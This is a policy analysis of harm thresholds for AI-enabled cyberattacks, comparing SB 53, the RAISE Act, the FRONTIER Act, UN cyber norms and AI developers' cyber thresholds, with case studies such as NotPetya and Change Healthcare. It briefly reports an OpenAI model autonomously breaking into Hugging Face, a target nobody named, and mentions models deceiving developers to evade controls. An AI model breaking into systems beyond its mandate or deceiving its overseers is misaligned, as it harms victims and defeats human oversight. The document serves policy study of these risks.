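The causation tests in the original RAISE Act and California's SB 53 can lead to different results. Suppose a criminal starts an agent built on an open-weight model, and the agent drains $2 billion from a payment company on its own. The original RAISE Act counted harm by "an intervening human actor" only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the actor's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced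 the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this standard narrower than California's. The developer could argue that the misuse was possible but not probable, which would be a weaker defence under SB 53.

SB 53 also leaves out some harms. It doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as lost property, and its definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm from information a model outputs if the public can get much the same information elsewhere, though this exclusion hardly matters for autonomous attacks, where the harm comes from what the model does.

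Illinois has joined the other two states in enacting a law, which takes effect on the same day as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

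Congress is considering the same figures in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would set the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would also cover models that provide assistance "not otherwise publicly available" in developing or releasing a cyber weapon. The summary lists no autonomy requirement for that clause, so the clause could cover an attack that people direct from start to finish.

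LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since 23 July. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a separate bill, which would also override state AI laws. The state thresholds might then stop applying.

### Risks to report, not acts to avoid

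The figures in SB 53 determine which risks a developer must assess and report. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report, makes false statements or departs from its own framework.

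The act does not forbid causing the harm. A developer whose model did $5 billion of damage would comply with the act if it had followed its framework and reported on time, although its victims could still sue under other laws.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act were closer to a red line because they barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul's amendments removed the ban from the RAISE Act. Drafters can borrow the figures from state law, but they can't cite them as evidence that legislators have agreed to prohibit anything.

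### Four attacks measured against the thresholds

Attacks by people show how the figures would apply. Suppose an AI agent had carried out each of the following attacks without supervision, so that only the amount of harm was in question.

NotPetya was a worm that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and it spread to companies around the world. Nayak and colleagues put the damage at an estimated $10 billion across 65 countries. Wired magazine had reported the same total in 2018, citing a White House estimate. It also reported company losses, including $870 million at the drug maker Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

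Change Healthcare handles payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. A ransomware gang disabled it in February 2024. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, paid a $22 million ransom and reported that the attack cost it a total of $3.09 billion that year.

Jaguar Land Rover stopped making cars for about five weeks after an attack at the end of August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates major incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), spread over more than 5,000 organisations. The carmaker reported £196 million of exceptional costs from the attack for the quarter to September.

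Synnovis runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A ransomware attack in June 2024 cost it £32.7 million and forced hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. A year later King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors.

| Attack | Narrow count of the loss | Broad count of the loss | Over $1 billion? |
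|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | $870 million (Merck alone) | $10 billion (all victims) | Yes, if all victims count together |
| Change Healthcare | $22 million (ransom) | $3.09 billion (all costs to the owner in 2024) | Yes, if response costs count |
| Jaguar Land Rover | About $260 million (exceptional costs) | About $2.5 billion (whole economy) | Yes, if lost production counts |
| Synnovis | Just over $40 million | Just over $40 million | No |

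The result for Jaguar Land Rover depends on whether lost business counts as lost property. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", so scrambled data and ransom payments probably count. The income an idle factory fails to earn is harder to call property, and insurers usually treat it as a separate kind of loss. SB 1047's clause on critical infrastructure avoided this problem by referring simply to "damage". A red line meant to cover serious financial losses should refer to economic loss and name lost production.

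Lost business is hard to count because some of it comes back. Jaguar Land Rover could make up some of its lost production later. In an American Hospital Association survey in March 2024, 94% of hospitals reported a financial effect from the Change Healthcare attack, but much of this was late payment, which is only a temporary loss. Counting every missed payment in the first month would exaggerate the harm. Measuring net loss after a year would be more accurate, but would take far too long in an emergency.

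Recovery costs matter most in the Change Healthcare attack. By the end of September 2024, UnitedHealth had counted $2.457 billion in costs, of which $1.521 billion was for direct response and the rest came from business disruption. Repair costs are a normal measure of property damage, but response costs also include things like notifying people whose data the criminals took. Counting all of them also makes an attack look worse when the victim responds thoroughly. Counting only the reasonable cost of restoring the service would reduce this effect.

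Even one company's loss can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the source. Wired put Merck's loss at $870 million, but Merck later claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers.

### One incident or thousands

NotPetya spread worldwide from one release of one worm, so most people would call it a single incident. An agent that breaks into victims one at a time is harder to classify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites the FBI's figures for 2024, when 859,532 complaints reported $16.6 billion in losses. That is about $19,300 per complaint, so an agent would need to rob roughly 52,000 average victims to take $1 billion. It would cross the threshold only if the whole campaign counted as one incident, because the loss from each break-in would be far too small.

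SB 53's drafting history supports the narrower reading. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final text has only "single incident", and a court could infer that legislators meant to exclude campaigns. The draft analysed for the California State Assembly in July 2025 still included "damage to rights in money or property", which fits stolen savings better than the final wording. That draft counted casualties only above 100 people, so the legislature later lowered the casualty threshold while apparently narrowing the law's coverage of theft.

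A rule that counts each incident separately is easy to evade under a conduct line. An attacker who did $150 million of damage to each of ten companies would cause $1.5 billion of harm without crossing the line. SB 1047 would have prevented this kind of evasion for attacks on critical infrastructure, because it also covered a "series of cyberattacks." A treaty could count the total harm from all the attacks that one operator or one agent carries out within a year.

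That solution fails if hundreds of unrelated criminals download the same model, because their attacks share no plan or operator, only the release. A release line should therefore be based on an estimate of all the harm the release makes possible in a year, rather than on one large incident. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53's threshold applies to a single incident while estimates of cybercrime are annual, and their own method uses expected annual harm.

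### Counting deaths

The hospital trust has confirmed one death linked to the Synnovis attack, which is at least 50 deaths or serious injuries short of SB 53's threshold. The act does not define "serious injury". The total could be higher if a delayed transfusion or a postponed cancer operation counted, but someone would have to trace what happened to thousands of patients to find out.

Causation is hard to prove even for one patient. In 2020 a woman died after a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital diverted her ambulance to another city. German prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide but concluded that she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway. "Materially contribute" is an easier test to meet than the one the prosecutors applied, and a delay that was one of several causes might be enough.

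Researchers can use statistics to detect deaths that no investigator can link to a particular attack. The health researchers Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so the full number is probably higher. If nearly six years of attacks killed about 50 people in this group, a threshold of more than 50 deaths in one incident will exclude almost any hospital attack.

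SB 53 also doesn't count deaths and property damage together. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both limits. Drafters could fix this by expressing each harm as a fraction of its limit and adding the fractions. The 40 deaths would be 80% of one limit and the $900 million would be 90% of the other. The total of 170% is more than 100%, so the attack would cross the red line.

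### Harm that has not happened yet

Nobody knows how much an attack costs until well after it happens. In April 2024, UnitedHealth expected the Change Healthcare attack to cost it up to $1.6 billion that year, about half the eventual figure. A developer could therefore only guess at how to comply with a rule based on actual losses.

The state laws partly answer this by defining a foreseeable risk. A developer has to assess what its model might do before release, without waiting for actual losses. This makes the threshold usable but less exact, because two competent analysts can forecast very different losses. The NotPetya attackers were targeting Ukraine, and a forecast that considered only Ukrainian companies would have missed most of the corporate losses that Wired listed. A treaty could require forecasts to include an attack's spread beyond its target, and could name past incidents as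 reference points.

The duty to report incidents still depends largely on actual harm. New York's amended act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The developer therefore doesn't have to wait for a final count of losses, but within three days it may have little idea whether they will reach $1 billion.

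Failed attacks are a bigger gap. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Only one clause requires no injury or loss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report unless the model had also deceived OpenAI.

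The original RAISE Act would have handled this better. Its list of safety incidents included stolen weights, unauthorised use, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would very likely have qualified. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend expanded incident reporting, among other things, by 16 November.

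The natural solution for a red line on conduct is to judge an attempt by the harm it would have done if it had succeeded, much as criminal law treats attempted murder. An agent that tried to shut down a national payment system but failed because of a typo in its code would still have crossed the line.

### Alternatives to a dollar figure

A fixed dollar threshold, such as the one billion dollars in SB 53, gives more weight to losses in rich countries. That sum is about 0.003% of America's annual economic output but nearly all of Vanuatu's, so an AI agent could ruin Vanuatu's economy without reaching the threshold. The Pacific state's government has already lost most of its computer systems for weeks, after a cyberattack in November 2022.

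Measuring loss relative to national output would correct this but set the threshold too high for large economies. If the threshold were 1% of annual output, an attack on the United States would have to cost about $300 billion, thirty times what NotPetya cost worldwide. A better rule would set the threshold at $1 billion or 1% of an affected country's annual output, whichever is lower. Countries with economies above $100 billion would use the $1 billion threshold, and Vanuatu's would be about $11 million. One badly hit company could lose that much, so governments might want a higher percentage for very small economies.

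Neither version covers harm that costs little money. The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The financial loss was small, but many people would consider cutting off a region's heating and light in winter a serious attack.

Drafters could measure harm by how many people lose a service and for how long. EU rules for online services adopted in 2018 treated an outage as substantial if it exceeded five million user-hours, the number of users multiplied by the hours they went without. The Ukrainian attack comes to at most 1.35 million customer-hours, so a treaty would need a lower threshold to cover it. The same total can also describe very different events. Five million people without water for an hour and 30,000 without it for a week both come to about five million user-hours, but only the second group is in danger.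 A minimum duration, set separately for water, electricity and payments, would help distinguish such cases.

Severity scales combine several kinds of harm in one rating. The Cyber Monitoring Centre uses a scale from 1 to 5 based on financial loss and the share of British organisations affected, and put the Jaguar Land Rover attack in category 3. The US government's scale, published in 2016, runs from 0 to 5 and depends more on judgement. Its highest level is for an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or people's lives. Nayak and colleagues propose rating harm from 0 to 1 for infrastructure, democratic processes, finance, healthcare and supply chains, and recording whether it is local, national or transnational.

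A scale can include a power cut that costs little and a theft that injures nobody. But someone has to assign the rating, and a government accused of an attack will not accept its victim's number. Nayak and colleagues give illustrative ratings but no procedure that would lead two rival governments to the same score. A scale would work better for deciding how urgently to respond than for defining a prohibited act.

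A high threshold could also make it easier for governments to defend attacks that fall below it. A government that had signed a treaty with a $1 billion threshold could describe an attack costing $800 million as compliant, and states have few other agreed limits on how they treat each other in cyberspace. Criminal law would still apply below the threshold, so hacking a hospital would remain a crime however little it cost. The treaty could also state that it authorises nothing below the threshold, and require governments to report and investigate smaller attacks. A lower threshold would cover more attacks directly, but each reduction makes it more likely that a state will be accused of breaking the rule over an ordinary crime committed from its territory.

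### What the Beijing phrase would need

To replace "serious financial losses", drafters would have to choose an amount, state that it includes lost production and reasonable recovery costs, decide which attacks to add together, and provide a way to keep the amount current. SB 1047 would have adjusted its figure for inflation every year. SB 53's figure is fixed, and the act's annual review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the harm figures. After 20 years of 3% inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $550 million in today's money, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller attacks without anyone deciding that it should.

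"Equivalent harm" requires an exchange rate between money and other kinds of harm. SB 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which implies about $20 million per person. The original RAISE Act implied $10 million. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023, which would make $1 billion equivalent to about 76 deaths. Legislators probably didn't derive their figures this way, and few diplomats would want to defend a price for a life. Diplomats can avoid having to do so by setting separate limits for deaths and injuries, economic loss, and people deprived of an essential service, any one of which would trigger the rule.

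Even a precise amount would do little to clarify the Beijing sentence, because it bans an ability, and how much an attack costs depends at least as much on the victim as on the attacker's skill. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that intruders used stolen login details to enter Change Healthcare through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication (a second check besides the password). That takes far less skill than finding a zero-day in a hardened browser, yet it led to a loss of over $3 billion. Almost any competent hacking agent is "able to" cause serious losses if it finds a careless company that a whole industry depends on.

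A severity threshold is therefore much more useful in a conduct line, where it separates a national emergency from a petty theft. Testers judging a model before anyone misuses it have no losses to measure. On a cyber range, they see only which systems the model defeated and how well those systems were defended. For a capability line or a release line, drafters would do better to specify the kind of target and its defences, and use past losses to decide which targets to include.

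## Lines drawn around targets

A red line can also prohibit any attack that damages particular targets, such as hospitals or power grids. Nobody would have to add up losses or compare deaths with dollars to tell whether the rule had been broken. It would cover the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, even though the losses were small. Drafters would have to decide which targets to protect, and how to treat an attack on something else that ends up harming one of them.

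Governments already have a voluntary rule of this kind. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Paragraph 13(f) of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) asks states not to "conduct or knowingly support" activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its services to the public. This norm covers only activity that violates the state's obligations under international law.

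### The norm and its conditions

Other norms in the same paragraph cover protection and emergency response. Under norm 13(g), states should protect their own critical infrastructure. Under norm 13(h), they should help when another state's infrastructure comes under attack, and act on appropriate requests to stop malicious activity coming from their territory. Norm 13(k) covers computer emergency response teams, the specialists who help victims during an attack. States should not harm another country's teams or use their own to attack anyone.

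In December 2015, the General Assembly called on all members to follow the experts' report. Another United Nations expert report in 2021 repeated each norm and explained how to apply it. States adopted the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) by consensus. It restates 13(f) and extends the concern to critical information infrastructure, the networks and data on which other essential services depend.

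The norm is voluntary and forbids only what international law already forbids, and states disagree about what that is. Suppose one state shuts down another's water company for a day and nobody gets hurt. Many governments would call this a violation of sovereignty, but Britain has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. On the British view, the shutdown would be compatible with the norm unless it broke some other rule. The summary at the front of the 2015 report doesn't mention that the norm covers only operations that violate international law, so anyone who reads only the summary will think the norm is stronger than it is. Norm 13(k) has no such condition.

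Diplomats usually describe the norms as rules for peacetime, although 13(f) doesn't use the word. The norm doesn't forbid attacks that are lawful in war, such as one on a power station that supplies an air-defence base, provided that the expected civilian harm isn't excessive. Pakistan wants a stricter rule, and in July 2026 its delegate asked for healthcare, energy and water to be "strictly off-limits during peace and conflict", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

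The word "intentionally" clearly applies to damage, but it may not apply to impairment. If it doesn't, a state could break the norm by accident, for example when a spying tool crashes a hospital's computers. The 2015 summary uses the shorter phrase "intentionally damages or otherwise impairs", which suggests that the experts meant deliberate acts in both cases.

Copying data or waiting inside a network is neither damage nor impairment, so Volt Typhoon's years in American infrastructure probably didn't break the norm.

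### Eleven years of breaches and complaints

Critics can point to the cyberattack that cut off electricity in part of Ukraine on 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia was one of the 20 countries whose experts had written the norm. The EU imposed sanctions on the officers' unit in 2020, but none of the officers is known to have stood trial.

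*AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that the norms lack "agency" because they depend on action by the Security Council, which can rarely agree on a response to a cyberattack. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), an assessment by the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, concludes that security in cyberspace has worsened and that many governments are adding offensive operations to their national strategies.

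Counts of attacks are weaker evidence. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, 2026), a report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cites more than 420 million cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in a year, a rise of 30%. That is about 13 every second, so most must be automated probes. The total also doesn't separate attacks by governments from those by criminals, who are not bound by the norm.

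Defenders of the norm reply that it gives states a common standard for condemning an attack. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces used. It also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. When the EU blamed Russia that May, it could add that the attack went against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had agreed to.

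At the July 2026 meeting, Colombia's delegate said the main problem was putting the norms into practice, not a shortage of norms. Cuba's delegate answered that voluntary norms depend on political will and can only be a step towards binding ones. Russia also pressed for binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAMIB. But making 13(f) binding would change little, because it covers only acts that binding law already forbids. States mainly lack an agreed way to establish who carried out an attack and hold them accountable.

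A Chinese protest in March 2026 casts some doubt on the idea of a common standard. News media had reported that the US Department of War was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks, to find flaws that the United States could exploit in a conflict. *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms* (Zhao, 2026), a Chinese state-media account, reports that Beijing raised its concerns through several channels.

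*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) accuses Washington of carrying out attacks and "pre-positioning against China's critical infrastructure" even before it used AI. It does not mention the UN norm. Citing the norm would have been awkward, since reconnaissance that impairs nothing doesn't break it, and the United States could have responded by citing Volt Typhoon. The protest is still useful to drafters because it shows that a government may object to an AI system searching its power grid for flaws long before anything stops working.

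### The UN Global Mechanism

Since March 2026 the norms have had a permanent forum, the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity, which is open to all member states. Meyer (2026) observes in *Global Cyber Security* that technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced earlier efforts to devise norms. The Mechanism will hold a review conference every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

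Its first full meeting took place in New York from 20 to 24 July, and two working groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, one group, led by Australia and Egypt, will discuss how new threats and technologies affect critical infrastructure, and the other, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, will discuss what countries need in order to protect it. South Africa has asked for the first group to examine norms 13(f), (g) and (h).

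An AI version of the infrastructure norm would fit that agenda, but every state would have to accept it. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord expects this consensus rule to produce "lowest-common-denominator agreements". Bean reports in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* that negotiators did water down language on implementing the norms to reach agreement in 2025.

Two UN forums could also both leave out military use of AI for hacking. The United States and Israel opposed detailed text on AI threats in the 2025 negotiations because they considered it outside the mandate, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*. In July, UNIDIR noted requests not to duplicate the UN's other discussions of AI. But the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance deals only with non-military AI, so it is a poor place to negotiate limits on military hacking agents.

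Brazil's delegate offered a way around this, saying the norms have lasted because they focus on actions rather than technologies. On that view, states could declare that 13(f) applies when an AI system does the damage. This would be easier than negotiating a new norm, but it would not solve the problem of intent.

### Three ways to word a rule for AI

The 2015 norm works best when an official has chosen what to attack. An autonomous agent may choose a target that nobody named, as OpenAI's model did with Hugging Face, or reach a protected one by following a connection from its intended target. If a government's agent broke into a hospital in either of these ways, the government could truthfully say that it had not intended the attack.

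Drafters could build on the norm in at least three ways:

- **State ban:** No state may use an AI system to damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public.
- **Human choice:** No AI system may attack critical infrastructure that a person has not selected as a target.
- **Keep-out duty:** Anyone who runs an AI agent able to break into computer systems must keep it out of critical infrastructure, unless the owner consents.

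| Case | State ban | Human choice | Keep-out duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer orders an agent to shut down a foreign hospital | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden |
| A state's agent attacks an arms factory and spreads to a hospital | Unclear, since nobody meant to harm the hospital | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A gang's agent picks a hospital by itself | Not covered, unless a state supports the gang | Forbidden | Forbidden |
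| A state's agent explores a power company's network and damages nothing | Not covered | Not covered if a person chose the company | Forbidden |

The human-choice rule is the weakest on its own, because it would forbid an agent's mistake but not an officer's order to do the same thing. The keep-out duty covers every case, but the major powers would resist it because it would end AI-run spying on foreign telephone and energy companies. A more realistic treaty might apply the state ban to all critical infrastructure and add a keep-out duty for a short list of targets.

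A list of forbidden networks would never be complete, so the safer way to comply with a duty to keep out of them is to confine the agent to a list of permitted networks. The 2021 United Nations report already encourages governments to review and oversee any operation that might affect another state's infrastructure. For an AI agent, reviewers could check the list of permitted networks and test on a cyber range whether the agent stays within it.

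Naming targets is much less useful in a rule about what a system is able to do. Breaking into a shoe company's office network takes largely the same skills as breaking into a hospital's. Only some targets, such as the controllers in a power station, require special knowledge that testers can measure separately.

### Where protection begins and ends

Each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. The 2021 report gives examples, including healthcare, energy, water, education, financial services, transport, telecommunications and elections, but adds that states may designate others. Ghana told the July meeting that it has identified 13 sectors and registers the infrastructure in them. South Africa's 2019 law instead bases the decision on whether the economy, national security, public safety or essential services depend on the infrastructure. The American list has 16 sectors,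 including arms manufacturing and commercial facilities such as casinos. The arms factory in the table could therefore be critical infrastructure too, although 13(f) might not protect it because it provides no service to the public.

If a government designates almost everything as critical infrastructure, the red line becomes too broad for others to accept. It can't expect other states to respect a secret list, but publishing the exact sites would help attackers. Some countries have no complete list. The Pacific Islands Forum told the United Nations meeting that its members were at different stages of identifying their critical infrastructure. A rule that depended on national lists could therefore give the least protection to the countries that would struggle most to recover. A treaty could avoid this by protecting a few functions everywhere, such as hospital care and drinking water, and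 letting states add others by public notice.

Suppliers are harder to classify. The attacks on Synnovis and Change Healthcare disrupted hospital care, though neither company is a hospital. The 2025 United Nations report warns that cloud services and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' computers) are increasingly vulnerable. A treaty that protected every hospital supplier would cover most large technology companies, but if it protected none, an attacker could disable a hospital through its supplier.

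The better solution is to protect the service rather than the company. Breaking into a cloud provider to steal a bank's emails would then not cross the line, but shutting down the servers that hold a hospital's records would. However, an agent inside the provider's network may lack information about whose data each server holds. The agent should therefore not shut down or alter a shared server unless its operator has established who depends on that server.

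The International Committee of the Red Cross warned the July meeting that technology companies provide similar services to armed forces and civilians, which exposes civilians when a company becomes a target. The satellite network attacked in 2022 had military users in Ukraine and civilian users in countries that were not at war. Few states would accept a treaty that banned every attack on shared networks, because it would stop their armies from disrupting much of an enemy's communications, but allowing all such attacks would give civilians little protection in wartime. An agent that discovers a new route halfway through an attack may also lack reliable information about which civilians depend on that route.

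Damage can also spread from a target that nobody would think to protect. NotPetya reached its first victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread from there. A rule based only on the first target would miss some of the worst attacks. Covering every later effect would punish operators for harm they couldn't have predicted, so drafters could limit responsibility to harm that a careful operator would have foreseen. They could also forbid agents from copying themselves onto machines outside the permitted networks, because an operator who allows that can't know how far the damage will spread.

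### Shorter lists

The narrowest serious proposal protects nuclear command systems. Sisson and Jiang both support it, though Sisson's version would still allow attacks that a human initiates. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in the Jerusalem Post, sees human control over nuclear weapons as an important point of agreement between the two countries, even as both show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems. Nuclear command systems are hard to identify, however, because they are secret and some also serve conventional forces. An agent can't avoid a system it doesn't recognise, so in practice it would have to stay on networks its operator had approved.

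The integrity of financial data is another candidate. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposed that the G20 countries promise not to manipulate the data and algorithms of financial institutions, wherever they are stored. G20 finance ministers warned that year about malicious attacks on financial services, but they didn't adopt the promise. Its wording covers data held by cloud providers. It doesn't prohibit spying, since reading a bank's records doesn't change them. But an agent could take a bank offline for a week without altering any balances, so a red line against serious financial losses would also have to prohibit cutting off access to the data.

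A red line around hospitals has the broadest support. Pakistan and Jiang both include healthcare in their lists, and more than a hundred international lawyers signed a 2020 statement that international law already protects healthcare from harmful cyber operations. Hospitals also have special protection in war, so a red line around them would need fewer wartime exceptions than one around power grids. A keep-out duty for AI agents is therefore best started with hospitals.

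An agent would still need a way to recognise a hospital's computers. The Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable equivalent of the red cross on an ambulance, to mark medical and humanitarian systems. A treaty could require every hacking agent to check for the emblem and leave any system that carries it. Criminals could also use the emblem to find hospitals, though most can already find them without it.

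## Dangerous in absolute terms or compared with what attackers already have

Criminals disabled Synnovis and Change Healthcare without an autonomous agent. An agent able to do the same would be dangerous, but it might not make hospitals much less safe than they already are. A system crosses an absolute threshold by performing a specified feat, such as compromising a hardened network without human help, regardless of what attackers can already do. It crosses a relative threshold by providing a specified amount of uplift over a baseline, such as making a novice three times as likely to succeed.

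Whether a threshold is absolute or relative to what attackers already have affects which systems a rule covers. An agent that only repeats what free hacking software already does could cross an absolute threshold, but not a relative one whose baseline includes that software. A chatbot that can't attack anything by itself but lets a ransomware gang handle three times as many victims would cross only a relative threshold.

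### What developers have written

AI developers use both absolute and relative thresholds, and some combine the two. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a relative threshold. The table also includes OpenAI's High level, as of April 2025, and the threshold wordings from Microsoft, Amazon, Magic, Meta and the Emirati company G42 that Jackson and colleagues collected in January 2026.

| Developer | What crosses the threshold | Baseline |
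|---|---|---|
| Google | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | Material uplift that lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Microsoft (High) | Meaningful uplift for a low- to medium-skilled attacker in highly disruptive attacks | Not stated |
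| Magic | Zero-days or attacks on critical infrastructure become at least ten times cheaper for an expert | Not stated |
| Meta | Outcomes such as the automated compromise of a fully patched company network | Partly black-market prices |
| OpenAI (High) | Removing existing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | None |
| G42 | Automating powerful attacks that could cause critical damage | None |
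| Anthropic | No cyber threshold as of July 2026 | – |

Magic's policy also contains an absolute test. A model crosses the threshold if a talented computer science undergraduate using it, with three months and $1 million of computing, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Meta's zero-day threshold is similar, since it concerns flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find.

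Anthropic once listed cyberattacks in its policy without deciding on a threshold, and a rewrite in February 2026 dropped the category. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. The policy changes listed in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) don't include a cyber threshold.

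Anthropic still restricts hacking. It held back Mythos Preview in April, and its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's generally available models block most cyber work. But without a threshold, outsiders cannot tell in advance which test result would lead Anthropic to restrict a model.

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, find five weaknesses in the industry's thresholds:

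- They concentrate on spectacular new attacks and may miss steady improvements in ordinary ones.
- They are yes-or-no cut-offs, with no probabilities attached.
- They depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "material".
- They often leave the baseline unclear, or use earlier AI models as the baseline.
- They don't make clear whether the developer is judging the model alone or in the hands of a novice or an expert.

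The objection to cut-offs is weaker for a red line, because a red line needs a definite answer to whether a system has crossed it. The other four objections apply to a treaty as much as to a company policy. A cut-off can also be numerical. OpenAI's 2023 draft suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. A later version dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could find no reason for the change.

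### Measuring the increase in dollars

Anterola and colleagues propose a common unit for thresholds, the expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they calculate:

Expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × loss per success

The harm that AI adds is the result with AI minus the result without it, summed over all types of attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 20%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. If attempts still rise to 1,500 but defenders use the same model to lower the success rate to 5%, the expected harm is $75 million, which is $25 million less than without the model.

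Anterola and colleagues' baseline for harm without AI is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending. It includes the cost of defence but not stolen intellectual property. Because it dates from early 2026, when criminals were already using AI, it probably includes some of the harm from AI that they want to compare with it.

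They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimate how much Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume the model adds 5,000 attempts with a 60% success rate, which would add $12 billion. The 60% comes from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, which Mythos completed in 6 of 10 runs.

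This figure depends heavily on the assumed success rate and on which attempts it applies to. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4% instead of 60%. At 8.4%, the model would add only about $1.7 billion in harm. But the original calculation applies the 60% rate only to the extra attempts. If the existing gangs also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm would be $32 billion.

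The table groups their results by the attacker's level of skill, from petty criminals (1) to states (5).

| Level | Types of attack | Harm without AI | Added by AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 22% |
| 2 | Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small companies | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 17% |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 12% |
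| 4 | Zero-day attacks on hardened organisations, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.4% |
| 5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, national-scale intrusions | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.03% |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 14% |

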